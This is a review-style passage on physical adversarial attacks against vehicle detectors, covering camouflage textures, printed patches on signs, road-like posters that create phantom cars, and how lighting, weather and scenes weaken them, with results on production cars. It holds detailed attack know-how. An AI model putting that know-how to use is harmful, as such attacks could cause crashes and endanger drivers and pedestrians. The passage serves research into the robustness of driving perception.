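- Parts of a car hide other parts. A camera 1.5 metres above the road looks down on the bonnet of a low car but can't see the roof of a tall van, so any pattern on that roof is wasted.

A loss that lowers only the "car" score can also tie the pattern to one type of vehicle, because the detector may still classify a camouflaged bus as a bus. Suryanto and colleagues therefore lower whichever class score is highest.

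### From CAMOU to DTA

CAMOU was the first method to make adversarial camouflage for cars in a 3D simulator. Gradients couldn't pass through the simulator's renderer, so CAMOU alternated between training a network to predict the detector's score for a camouflaged car and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). Enlarge-and-Repeat (ER), a 2020 method, used a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the best patterns found so far. Both methods produce a small tile that repeats over the whole car.

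Differentiable renderers let attackers optimise the texture directly. Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), from 2021, tries to make the pattern attract less attention from both the model and human observers, but it covers only part of the car. The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), from the same year, covers the whole body. *FCA* reports that the attack also outperformed a full-coverage version of DAS, so coverage was not its only advantage. Both attacks fit the texture to one mesh.

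The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA), from 2022, again uses a repeating tile, and renders it with a neural network that learns to reproduce realistic shadows and reflections. An attacker can put a DTA tile on any car, but the method optimises the tile on only one car, and its simple projection distorts the tile on surfaces that aren't flat.

### A pattern that doesn't depend on one mesh

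ACTIVE, the method of Suryanto and colleagues, improves the projection and optimises the tile on several cars at once. It uses triplanar mapping, which projects the tile onto the car from the front, the side and above. Each point on the surface takes its colour from the direction it faces most directly. Let $p$ be a point on the car, $n$ the direction at right angles to the surface there, and $a$ the axis along which $n$ is largest. With $b$ and $c$ for the other two axes and $s$ for the size of the tile $\eta$, the colour is

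$$T(p)=\eta\big(p_b \bmod s,\; p_c \bmod s\big)$$

The formula contains no UV coordinates, so a longer car carries more copies of the tile instead of stretching it. The tile still stretches on slopes, but never by more than a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, because $n$ has length 1 and its largest component is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{3}$.

Suryanto and colleagues optimised the tile on five simulated cars: an Audi E-Tron, a Citroën C3, a Mercedes-Benz coupé, a Nissan Patrol and a Charger. They held out five others: a BMW GrandTourer, an Audi A2, a Mercedes-Benz C-Class, a Jeep Wrangler and a Tesla Model 3. For comparison, they re-ran CAMOU, ER and DTA on the Audi E-Tron alone and used the published DAS and FCA textures, which were also made for that car. The table gives average precision for YOLOv3, the detector all of these patterns were made to fool. A lower figure means a stronger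 attack.

| Pattern | Cars used to make it | Audi E-Tron | Five held-out cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | None | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Random colours | None | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary camouflage | None | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| DAS | Audi E-Tron | 88.5% | Not tested |
| FCA | Audi E-Tron | 76.9% | Not tested |
| CAMOU | Audi E-Tron | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| ER | Audi E-Tron | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| DTA | Audi E-Tron | 33.3% | 32.2% |
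| ACTIVE | Five, including the Audi | 19.5% | 22.6% |

The DTA result is the most informative. Its tile was optimised on a single car but worked about as well on five cars that the optimiser had never used. A pattern trained on one car body can therefore work on others. ACTIVE was trained on five cars and was stronger throughout, but its score rose slightly on the held-out cars.

CAMOU and ER look just as stable, but their effects were smaller to begin with. Ordinary camouflage did almost as well as either of them, so much of their effect may come from unusual paint, which confuses the detector on any body. Random colours provide a baseline for the effect of unusual paint. ACTIVE lowered average precision by 50.5 points more than random colours on the Audi and by 44.4 points more on the held-out cars, so it kept 88% of its advantage over that baseline.

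The held-out cars also appeared in different scenes, so body shape may not be the only cause of the small losses. All ten vehicles were passenger cars. Suryanto and colleagues separately tried the patterns on a truck and a Volkswagen bus, where ACTIVE again did better than the others.

The table can't show how badly a UV texture fails on a new body, because Suryanto and colleagues left DAS and FCA out of that test. FCA had already failed on the Audi, the car it was made for. It reduced YOLOv3's average precision to 52.1% in its original renderer but only to 92.3% in a more realistic simulator, largely because reflections hid the pattern. If the texture then failed on a second car, a tester could easily blame the new body for a problem that also occurred on the first.

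Against five detectors that ACTIVE hadn't been optimised on, the tile lowered average precision on the held-out cars by 27 to 44 points more than random colours did. Suryanto and colleagues also tested the pattern on a physical model of one of the held-out cars, the Tesla Model 3. They 3D-printed two at one-tenth scale, wrapped one in the pattern and photographed each 240 times. YOLOv3's average precision was 90.8% on the plain model and 8.8% on the camouflaged one, while YOLOv7's was 95.0% and 48.8%. They didn't print a model with random colours, so these drops include whatever effect any unusual paint job would have had.

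### Making a new texture for each vehicle

In RAUCA, Zhou and colleagues use a UV texture instead of a repeating tile. They argue that a tile may not land on the real car exactly where it landed during optimisation, whereas each printed piece of a UV texture has a fixed place on the body. They also correct a flaw in earlier UV methods, in which the optimiser never reached many points of the map and left them as random noise.

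The table gives average precision across six detectors in simulation. Of these, Zhou and colleagues used only YOLOv3 to make the RAUCA textures.

| Vehicle | Plain | ACTIVE | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi E-Tron | 75.1% | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Audi A2 | 70.1% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Nissan Patrol | 62.2% | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Boat | 85.8% | 69.8% | 14.5% |
| Plane | 94.9% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Zhou and colleagues optimised a new RAUCA texture for each vehicle. Their results therefore show that the method works on many bodies, even a plane, but not that a texture optimised for one body works on another.

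An attacker who knows which car will carry the pattern may not need a texture that also works on other cars. The only part of RAUCA that needs retraining for a new vehicle is the network that adds light and weather to the rendered image. Zhou and colleagues pretrained a version of this network on seven objects, which cut the retraining from 26 rounds to 5 for the Audi A2 and from 51 to 10 for the Nissan Patrol. The attacker then optimises a new texture for that vehicle.

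RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE shrank from nearly 14 points in simulation to about 5 on physical models. Zhou and colleagues stuck printed patterns on one-twelfth scale models of the Audi E-Tron and took 576 photographs of each. Average precision across the six detectors was 92.4% for plain paint, 49.7% for ACTIVE and 44.8% for RAUCA. One possible reason for the smaller lead is that stickers applied by hand don't reproduce the exact fit that the optimiser relied on, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

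### The same Audi in later studies

Many later studies use the same car. *CNCA* (2024) tests its patterns on 1:12 scale models of the Audi E-Tron, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) uses a 1:24 scale version of the same car. Keeping the car constant makes methods easier to compare, but many improvements can accumulate without anyone learning whether they work on another car body.

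In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also use the Audi E-Tron, but they attack systems that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view. They render each training scene with and without the Audi. The optimiser then adjusts the camouflage so that the system's internal map of the car resembles its map of the empty road. This takes about 20 hours on one graphics card.

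The test used a full-size Audi with the texture printed as a UV map and stuck on it, making it one of the few tests at true scale. With 150 samples for each paint scheme, the camouflage eliminated an average of 51.18% of the detections made with normal paint, across systems the texture hadn't been made for. This is good evidence that a texture can still work when moved from a simulated car to a real one of the same make, but the test included no other car body.

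*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) makes camouflage by editing images of vehicles and reports that average precision fell by at least 47.1% on detectors not used to make the patterns. In the physical test, the researchers projected the patterns onto 3D-printed cars. These results, too, concern new detectors and physical conditions, not whether a pattern made for one car body works on another.

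Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, optimise a texture against several detectors at once, but all their training images use the same mesh, so the car does not vary. They report that the texture also deceives detectors outside the training set, and that joint optimisation can make it disrupt image segmentation or depth estimation.

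### A still pattern that makes a car seem to move

The methods described so far try to hide a car from every angle. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, instead make the detector misplace the car by an amount that grows as the viewing angle changes. The detected 3D box drifts sideways over three successive frames, so the victim's software treats the car as cutting in and may brake. This is an offline attack because the pattern never changes.

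Such a pattern might depend unusually strongly on the body, because the car's shape determines which parts come into view as the victim passes. Ju and colleagues tested this by making patterns for SUVs and saloons and then swapping them, adapting each texture to the size and paintable surface of the new body. The table gives the average displacement of the box in the third frame.

| Car carrying the pattern | Pattern made for the same type | Pattern made for the other type |
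|---|---|---|
| SUV | 0.54 m | 0.35 m |
| Saloon | 0.51 m | 0.34 m |

The pattern kept about two thirds of its effect on the other type of car. The optimiser hadn't used the test scenes in either column, so unfamiliar scenes alone are unlikely to explain the loss. Changing the detector reduced the effect far more. Patterns made for a detector called BEVDet moved its box by 0.68 metres but moved the boxes of two other detectors by only 0.01 and 0.05 metres. The largest shift after any change of detector was 0.13 metres.

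The paper's highest average figures come from an easier test. Ju and colleagues grouped their scenes by type of car, its position relative to the victim and its direction of travel. Ten of these groups, including all the vans, were too small to split into training and test scenes, so the researchers optimised and tested the patterns on the same scenes. The average displacement in the third frame was 0.89 metres. An attack counted as successful if the planning software ordered braking of at least 3 m/s² within the three frames, which happened in 75.6% of cases.

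These averages give each group equal weight, although one group contains 19 scenes and another only 4. They show that the optimiser can find a pattern for an SUV, a saloon or a van on either side of the road, but they don't show that the pattern would work in a new scene.

Ju and colleagues ran a stricter test on the two largest groups, SUVs and saloons ahead of the victim on the right and travelling in the same direction. They optimised each pattern on four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. The average displacement was 0.52 metres, with success rates of 55.3% and 62.2% for two different sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The difference from 0.89 metres doesn't reflect generalisation alone, because the groups contain different traffic situations.

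Ju and colleagues also varied the number of training scenes from 5 to 45 while keeping the same 15 test scenes. The results were unstable with few training scenes and stabilized at around 35 to 40. A pattern for one type of car in one traffic situation thus needed dozens of examples before it worked consistently in new places.

Ju and colleagues ran all of these tests digitally, with no physical camouflaged car. They rendered the patterns onto vehicles in real photographs from the nuScenes dataset and used software to calculate how hard the victim would have braked. They chose scenes in which the target car stayed visible, was relevant to the victim's path and showed enough change in viewing angle. Without the viewing-angle filter, the displacement for BEVDet fell from 0.68 to 0.48 metres, so the success rates apply to favourable encounters.

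### How much of the failure is inherent

Part of the failure comes from how the texture is mapped. A UV texture can end up in the wrong places on a new mesh because the two models use different UV maps, even if the cars have similar shapes. Triplanar mapping or refitting the texture removes this problem. The results for DTA and ACTIVE suggest that, once it is removed, moving a pattern between ordinary passenger cars weakens the attack only slightly.

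A pattern shared across car bodies may unavoidably lose some effectiveness. The inequality for fixed and per-frame patterns also holds with car bodies in place of images, so one pattern for all bodies can't beat the best pattern for each. Most of RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE on the Audi, however, seems to come from better training images rather than from making the texture for one car. When Zhou and colleagues trained RAUCA in a single weather condition and with a more limited set of views, it lowered average precision on the Audi only to 23.3%, while ACTIVE, which uses the same tile on five cars, lowered it to 22.0%.

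Liu and colleagues use a measure that could test the point more directly. To choose which detectors to attack together, they compare the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ that two detectors produce for the same texture:

$$S=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the same changes to the texture help against both detectors, and a negative value means a change that helps against one tends to hurt against the other. Researchers could instead compute $S$ for two car bodies, keeping the tile and detector the same. Values near 1 would suggest that one pattern can work on both bodies, while strongly negative values would be evidence that the two shapes need conflicting changes to the pattern.

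When a pattern made for one passenger car fails on another, the evidence points to narrow methods rather than an inherent limit, at least if the pattern only needs to hide the car. The two-thirds result from Ju and colleagues suggests that shape matters more when the pattern has to produce a precise error. The question remains open for vans, buses and trucks, because few experiments have transferred a pattern to them and the full-size test used only an Audi.

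## How lighting, weather and road scenes weaken a fixed attack

An attack tuned to the right car and model can still fail when a cloud passes, because the camera records a darker, lower-contrast version of the printed pattern and the scene around it changes too. Some of the loss in effectiveness is physical, so better optimisation can't recover it. The rest comes from conditions the attacker could have sampled in advance.

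### From the image file to the camera's pixels

An attack pattern starts as an image file, in which each colour value can be anything from 0 to 1. A printer can't reproduce all of these colours. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a study of patches that hide cars from an overhead camera, therefore add a non-printability score to the loss:

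$$\text{NPS}(P)=\sum_{u,v}\;\min_{c\in C}\;\lVert p_{u,v}-c\rVert_2$$

Here $p_{u,v}$ is the colour at one point of the patch $P$, and $C$ is the set of colours the printer can produce. The score is zero if every colour in the patch is printable.

Next, light falls on the print. A matt surface reflects a fixed share of the light, its reflectance $r$. If $E$ is the illumination, $g$ is stray light from glare and $k$ is the camera's exposure gain, the camera records roughly

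$$v=\min\big(1,\;k\,(E\,r+g)\big)$$

Suppose two neighbouring areas of the pattern have reflectances of 0.8 and 0.2. In full light, with $E=1$, no glare and $k=1$, they reflect 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6. In shade, with $E=0.3$, they reflect 0.24 and 0.06, so the difference falls to 0.18.

The camera can restore the difference between the two areas by adjusting its exposure. If the whole scene is dim, a gain of about 3.3 brings the difference back to 0.6. But a camera usually sets its exposure for the whole image, so when the sign is in shade and the road is in sunlight, the gain stays near 1 and the difference near 0.18. A higher gain also amplifies sensor noise. If the noise is 0.02, the difference is 30 times the noise in full light and 9 times the noise in shade, whatever the gain.

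Too much exposure can also erase the pattern. With a gain of 5 in full light, both areas reach the camera's maximum of 1. Glare adds the same amount to both areas, so the difference between them remains but the pattern looks washed out. Coloured light changes $E$ separately for red, green and blue, which can remove the contrast between two colours but leave others intact.

Blur and compression then remove fine detail. A camera pixel that covers equal parts of the two shaded areas records their average, 0.15, and later processing cannot separate the two. Video compression commonly stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, so fine colour patterns tend to be lost first.

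Attackers allow for this with a second penalty, total variation, which discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) varied the penalty's weight for a patch placed around a car and measured how far the patch reduced the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object. The reduction was 33% without the penalty, 81% with a moderate one and 47% with the heaviest, which turned the patch into almost a single colour. These tests were digital, so printing can't explain the improvement, but the patch shrinks considerably before it reaches the detector, which may destroy fine detail in much the same way.

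### Realistic lighting on real road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much lighting and viewpoint matter for road signs in *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they estimated the perspective and the lighting, so that a program can paste any patch onto it with a matching slant and brightness. Their lighting model is

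$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. They estimate both from the light and dark pixels of the real sign. With $\alpha=0.3$, the two areas in the earlier example again differ by 0.18, whatever the value of $\beta$.

To check the model, they photographed 11 signs with and without a printed patch, each in four scenes with different lighting, and compared the photographed patches with rendered ones. The typical error in a pixel value was 0.11. The model treats red, green and blue alike, so it leaves out coloured light. It also can't represent a shadow that covers half a sign.

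Hingun and colleagues then attacked three detectors with full access to their weights. They made one patch for each class of sign, using a few dozen images that they kept out of the test. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or misclassified a sign that it would otherwise have found. They compared the results with those of a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work, that pastes a standard drawing of a sign onto a photograph. Each cell of the table gives the success rate in the simpler test, followed by the rate on real signs.

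| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 10 by 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| One, 10 by 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The smallest patch lost 29 to 50 percentage points on real signs, while the largest lost 13 to 18. A bigger patch is evidently stronger than it needs to be, which may be why early experiments with large stickers reported such high success rates. The simple test also ranked sign classes differently from the realistic one, so an attacker couldn't use it to find the most vulnerable signs.

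These gaps can't be attributed to any single factor, because the two tests differ in the lighting, the perspective and the sign itself, and Hingun and colleagues optimised a separate set of patches for each. To isolate the effect of lighting, they kept the realistic perspective but switched off the relighting, and the success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had a much smaller effect. Lighting therefore seems to cause a large part, but not all, of the loss.

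REAP may understate what a well-prepared attacker can do. Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might benefit from more training images than they allowed. They also made a separate patch for each sign and tested these patches on detectors they had trained to resist such attacks. This raised the success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% for YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% for DINO. These gains were at most 11 points, which is less than the effect of lighting on the undefended detectors.

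### Tests that change one condition at a time

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) noted that earlier studies usually tested in bright surroundings, so it introduced 20 virtual scenes with three levels of light.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested two printed patches in a real room, with household objects in front of a webcam, and changed one condition at a time. The "global" patch sits beside the objects and is meant to suppress every detection in the image, while the "local" patch covers part of one object. The study also repeated each change digitally to see whether a simulation would have predicted the result.

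One experiment tested a global patch with the camera's exposure time fixed while the light level rose from 4 to 61 lux, roughly the range from a dim street to a living room. Once the image became so bright that pixels reached their maximum value, the detector did as well as it did with no patch. In the digital version of the test, brightness made no difference.

The local patch gave less consistent results. The table shows the detector's confidence in each object, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

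| Condition | Person (a picture) | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Patch, 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Patch, 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Patch, 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

With more light, the attack on the person worked almost perfectly, while the attack on the racket almost stopped working. An attacker can't assume that bright light helps or dim light hurts. Schack and colleagues suggest that differences in clipping may explain the results, but call for further tests.

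Coloured light had a large effect too. Under some colours, the detector missed the bottle entirely, while under others its confidence stayed above 0.5 despite the patch. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to find the digital colour changes that best imitated a coloured lamp. For one lamp setting, the detector's mAP was 0.40 in the real room and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the simulation exaggerated the patch's strength. Part of this mismatch may come from the network, which had only 23 training images.

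Geometry was easier to simulate. In both the room and the digital version, the global patch still worked when tilted up to 40° away from the camera. It failed when rotated more than 20° in its own plane, even though the optimisation had included rotation.

Schack and colleagues used one indoor scene and ordinary printer paper, so their figures don't apply to roads. Their experiment does show that a patch can pass a digital brightness test and then fail under a real lamp.

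Outdoor tests have produced conflicting results about shade. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues tested a printed poster on the ground under five conditions. The poster resembles the road surface and makes a detector report a nonexistent car.

| Condition | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit | 344 | 49.4% |
| Partly covered | 210 | 43.8% |
| Wrinkled | 256 | 40.2% |
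| Shaded | 276 | 28.3% |
| Indoors | 292 | 19.5% |

Shade reduced the poster's effectiveness far more than wrinkles or partial covering did. The indoor result is harder to interpret because the light, the floor and the surroundings all changed together.

Du and colleagues found no such loss when they put patches on the roofs of parked cars and filmed them from above. They divided the average objectness score with the patch by the score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On a grey car, the ratio was 0.25 in both sun and shade. On a white car, the patch worked slightly better in shade (0.20) than in sun (0.29). One possible reason is that a poster made to look like tarmac has little contrast to lose, whereas the roof patches did not have to blend in.

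The same experiment also varied several conditions at once. At a second site, a car park, the roof patch gave a ratio of 0.21 on a blue car in shade, 0.51 on the grey car in sun and 0.75 on the white car in sun. The attack worked best on the shaded car, but no car at this site was filmed in both sun and shade, so the light may not be the reason. The white car's ratio also rose from 0.29 at the first site to 0.75 at the second, although it was parked in the sun both times. Du and colleagues had optimised the patches separately for each site, so this rise isn't a failure to generalise. The camera was higher at the car park, at about 60 metres instead of 40, and the surroundings were different.

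Two studies tested printed attacks at different distances. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places its pattern along the edge of a sign, reports that the attack succeeded less often as the camera moved away, but it used A4 prints, which are much smaller than real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign, photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. The researchers had made the bars using other models, so the six failed attacks may be due to the change of model as much as the distance. A car also needs to read a sign from much farther away than 4.58 metres.

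*PADetBench* (2024) varied weather, distance and camera angle in simulation and found that each could easily change an attack's strength. The attacks were also weaker than their original papers had reported. The likely reasons, according to *PADetBench*, are its more robust detectors and stricter conditions. Because both changed at once, the drop doesn't show how much weather or distance weakened the attacks.

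### How the surroundings compete with the pattern

Suppose a detector gives a stop sign a score of 0.9 against open sky and 0.7 against a row of shopfronts, and a patch lowers either score by 0.3. If the detector reports anything above 0.5, the patch hides the sign in front of the shops but not against the sky. Real networks don't combine evidence by simple addition, but the patch always has to outweigh whatever else in the image suggests a sign.

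Occlusion can help an attack by hiding part of the sign from the detector, or weaken it by hiding part of the patch. A branch can do either, and passing traffic can do both within a second. Wang and colleagues kept their posters clear of other objects in their digital tests, so those results don't measure the effect of traffic.

Attackers can also exploit a detector's use of context. *Attack Anything* (2024) alters only the background around a target, then compares detections of the same targets against clean and altered backgrounds. Du and colleagues tried a similar idea with three printed strips laid around a car. In digital tests, the strips reduced the car's objectness score by 81%, compared with 71% for a patch on its roof.

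On the street, the roof patch worked better than the strips, reversing the digital result. The patch left 25% of the score on the grey car and 29% on the white one, close to its digital result of 29%. The strips left 43% and 75%, compared with 19% digitally. The digital and street measures differ slightly, but the strips clearly lost much more of their effectiveness when printed.

Woo and Lee, who take their physical-test figures from Du and colleagues, suggest an explanation. A roof patch moves with the car and stays aligned with it. The effect of strips on the ground depends on their position relative to the car, which changes with the viewpoint and with small placement errors. A pattern placed in the car's surroundings is therefore more exposed to changes in them.

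The model's dependence on its training images complicates these effects. Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, studied segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as path, grass or tree to every pixel. Off-road scenes have few sharp boundaries, and their appearance changes with the season. The researchers merged a collection of 366 forest images with one of 1,076 images taken in four seasons, and trained two networks on the result.

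U-Net and LinkNet both reached an average overlap of 0.69 with the correct regions on clean validation images. When Deoli and colleagues attacked the test images with PGD, the overlap was 0.39 for U-Net and 0.58 for LinkNet under one type of noise limit, and 0.48 and 0.60 under another. The networks' equal accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to how much an attack would damage each one.

They also rebuilt the training images to contain only the features used by a network trained against attacks. Networks trained on these images reached an overlap of 0.68 to 0.72 on the rebuilt images, but only 0.57 to 0.60 on the original validation images. Even without an attacker, performance on one version of the dataset was a misleading guide to performance on the other.

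This is only indirect evidence about fixed patterns, because Deoli and colleagues computed new noise for every image. A direct test would be to optimise one perturbation on the forest collection and apply it unchanged to the four-season one.

### Posters that blend into the road

Wang and colleagues designed their method, AdvRoad, to make posters that look like tarmac to people and work in the particular scene where the attacker puts them.

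The first stage trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $n$ into a poster. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these posters from more than 2,000 drone images of real road. The generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the victim's detector. Training covers many street scenes and poster positions, as in EOT.

The second stage leaves the generator alone and searches for better random numbers for one scene $x$:

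$$n_{i+1}=n_i-\alpha\,\nabla_{n_i}J\big(F(R(x,G(n_i),t)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The generator $G$ makes a poster, $R$ renders it on the road at a randomly chosen position $t$, and $J$ measures how far the output of the detector $F$ is from the intended false car $y^{*}$. The search must stay near its starting point so that the poster keeps its road-like appearance. The attack is still offline because the attacker photographs the place and prints the poster before the victim arrives.

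Wang and colleagues digitally placed a poster 2,000 times in scenes from nuScenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car and nearly straight ahead or behind. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

| Detector and image network | Random poster | Photograph of a car | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
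| BEVDet, Swin | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

The method works on all six detectors, but the generator learns from the detector under attack, so the table doesn't show that a single poster works on all six. Against one detector, AdvRoad did only 4 points better than a flat photograph of a car, which needs no optimisation.

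The attack also depended on the poster's distance from the car. In scenes from KITTI, another driving dataset, the attack on BEVDet was strongest at 9 to 10 metres. Closer posters were partly outside the camera's view, and more distant ones covered too few pixels. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so the detector may detect the false car only briefly.

The second-stage search raised the success rate against BEVDet from 23.4% of placements, for a poster drawn at random from the trained generator, to 62.6%. Fitting the poster to the scene may explain only part of this 39-point gain, because the search also replaces a random poster with a carefully chosen one. A single poster chosen for its average effect over many scenes might have achieved some of the same gain. Wang and colleagues also tested each poster in the same scene they had fitted it to, so the higher figure may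 not hold as the car moves and the view changes.

AdvPoster, an earlier attack, uses one fixed poster for every scene and does not restrict how it looks. Under matched settings, it succeeded in 91% of placements against BEVDet and 82.6% against BEVFormer, well above the rates for AdvRoad, which fits its posters to each scene. Changing scenes therefore did little to protect these detectors from a conspicuous fixed pattern, and AdvRoad was weaker because its posters had to look like a road.

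For the outdoor trials, Wang and colleagues trained a detector for their own camera and site, then chose one poster to print. They measured the 49.4% success rate in sunlight on a model and at a site they knew well.

### Training a patch on bad weather

Attackers can try to make a pattern withstand weather by including weather in the optimisation. The evidence from aerial images is discouraging, though less so than the papers suggest.

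Du and colleagues added synthetic rain, snow, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight to their training images. The resulting roof patches did worse than patches trained without weather, even on test images with the same synthetic weather. At the first site, the patches trained with weather reduced the objectness score by 56% in bad weather, compared with 62% for the patches trained without it.

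Woo and Lee repeated the digital test in 2026 and reached the same conclusion, but they also reported mAP. In the table, a stronger attack has a higher score reduction and a lower mAP.

| Patch position | Test images | Score reduction, trained without weather | Score reduction, trained with weather | mAP, trained without weather | mAP, trained with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Clear | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
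| Roof | Synthetic weather | 64.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Around the car | Clear | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Around the car | Synthetic weather | 78.0% | 71.8% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Both sides | Clear | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| Both sides | Synthetic weather | 62.4% | 59.4% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

In every row, training with weather looks harmful by the first measure and slightly helpful by the second. Woo and Lee base their conclusion on the score reduction and describe the two measures as consistent. Both measures do show that optimised patches beat random ones, but they give opposite results for weather training. The differences in mAP are also small compared with the total drop from the 56.2% that the detector scored on clear images without a patch.

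Woo and Lee suggest that weather effects partly cover the patch and pull the optimisation in conflicting directions. Their settings support this idea, because the darkening factor ranged from 0 to 1. Some training images must therefore have been almost black, and images that show neither the patch nor the car add little to its training. A narrower range of weather might have worked better.

The finding applies to one detector in synthetic weather, with small cars seen from at least 40 metres above. It doesn't show that weather training would fail for a pattern on the back of a truck. Neither paper includes a physical test of a weather-trained patch.

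### Which losses wider training has reduced

Attackers have made the most progress in reducing the loss of strength caused by varied scenes. AdvPoster's result is strong evidence that one pattern, trained on enough streets, can work on many others if its appearance doesn't matter. Patterns that have to look natural still lose much of their strength and may need to be fitted to one place.

Training attacks on varied conditions has probably also made them less sensitive to moderate changes in angle and small colour errors, but few studies isolate the benefit. The camouflage method RAUCA produced a much stronger attack when trained on a wider range of weather and viewpoints, though both changed together. Wang and colleagues credit random changes in brightness and contrast for their poster still working after it was printed, but they did not test a poster made without those changes. Hingun and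 colleagues did run a comparison of this kind, and the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed changed by less than one percentage point when they added random colour changes to the optimisation.

Random colour changes may have added little because the training images already contained realistic lighting. Optimisation can account for a sign being in shade, but the printed pattern can't be brighter than the printer's white or darker than its black. Once a pattern uses that full range, the only remedies are to make it larger with coarser detail or to add a light source. A screen supplies its own light, although strong sun can wash it out. *SwitchPatch* uses the sensitivity to light as a trigger.

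Overexposure, strongly coloured light and misaligned context patterns also still weaken attacks. Attacks remain largely untested in real rain, fog and snow. In simulation, heavy rain defeated JackZebra even though it was trained over varied backgrounds. The outdoor trials by Du and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues compared only sun and shade.

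## Whether perception errors change what the vehicle does

Most of the success rates so far describe the output of a perception model, such as a missed sign or a misplaced box. Sceptics of both offline and online attacks argue that these rates are weak evidence of how a vehicle will behave, because the rest of the driving system already has to cope with a detector's mistakes. Trackers can follow an object through missed detections, some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, and the planner keeps revising its path, so an attack changes what the vehicle does only if its errors persist despite these mechanisms.

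### Printed patches against production cars

The best evidence for the sceptical view comes from tests on cars sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested patches meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and don't reveal which model they left out.

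The researchers chose three offline attacks that had already transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. These were RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022, which had reportedly fooled one unnamed commercial car. The code for all three was unavailable, so the researchers rebuilt them. They made each patch twice, once with YOLOv5 as the surrogate and once with Faster R-CNN, and then drove each car towards the printed signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

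C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both. The researchers tested six patches against each of these five functions and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. Only RP2 made with Faster R-CNN and SIB made with YOLOv5 worked, both against C2's stop-sign function and in all three runs. With the surrogate models swapped, both attacks failed every time on that function.

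The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car. One version of RP2 did better against C2 than RP2's reported rate of 18.9% on academic models would suggest, so a production car can evidently be more vulnerable than a research model.

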